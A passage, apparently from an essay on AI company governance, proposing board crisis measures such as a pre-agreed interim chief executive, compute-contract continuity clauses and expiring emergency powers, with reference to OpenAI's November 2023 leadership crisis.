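- An interim chief executive who has agreed in writing to serve and renews the promise every year. OpenAI's directors chose Murati without this and lost her support within a weekend.
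- A way to publish reasons within a day without naming the people who supplied them.
- A clause in each large computing contract that keeps the service running on the same terms for, say, six months after a change of leadership.
- Draft resolutions giving named directors emergency powers, including the power to pause a model, with an expiry date of the kind Romano wants for crisis laws.

The board could adopt most of this alone. The computing clause needs the supplier's agreement, which a customer as large as OpenAI has some leverage to negotiate. The company might also want suppliers to promise not to hire its whole staff, which would have prevented Microsoft's 2023 offer to OpenAI's employees. But a no-hire agreement between competitors can break US antitrust law, and it would take away the employees' best protection against a bad board.

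A plan written before a crisis may not fit the one that arrives. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that a finished draft is useless if nobody wants to use it when the crisis comes, but people will also use a draft that fits badly, as Congress did in 2002. Building the plan from separate parts helps, since directors could use the successor without the emergency powers.

The chief executive is a bigger problem for a company, because he usually sits on the board and would help write the plan for removing him. Directors who don't work at the company would have to write that part alone, or leave it to the trustees or foundation that appoints them. They should then tell the staff that the procedure exists, but keep the successor's name private. OpenAI's directors had no published procedure of this kind in November 2023.
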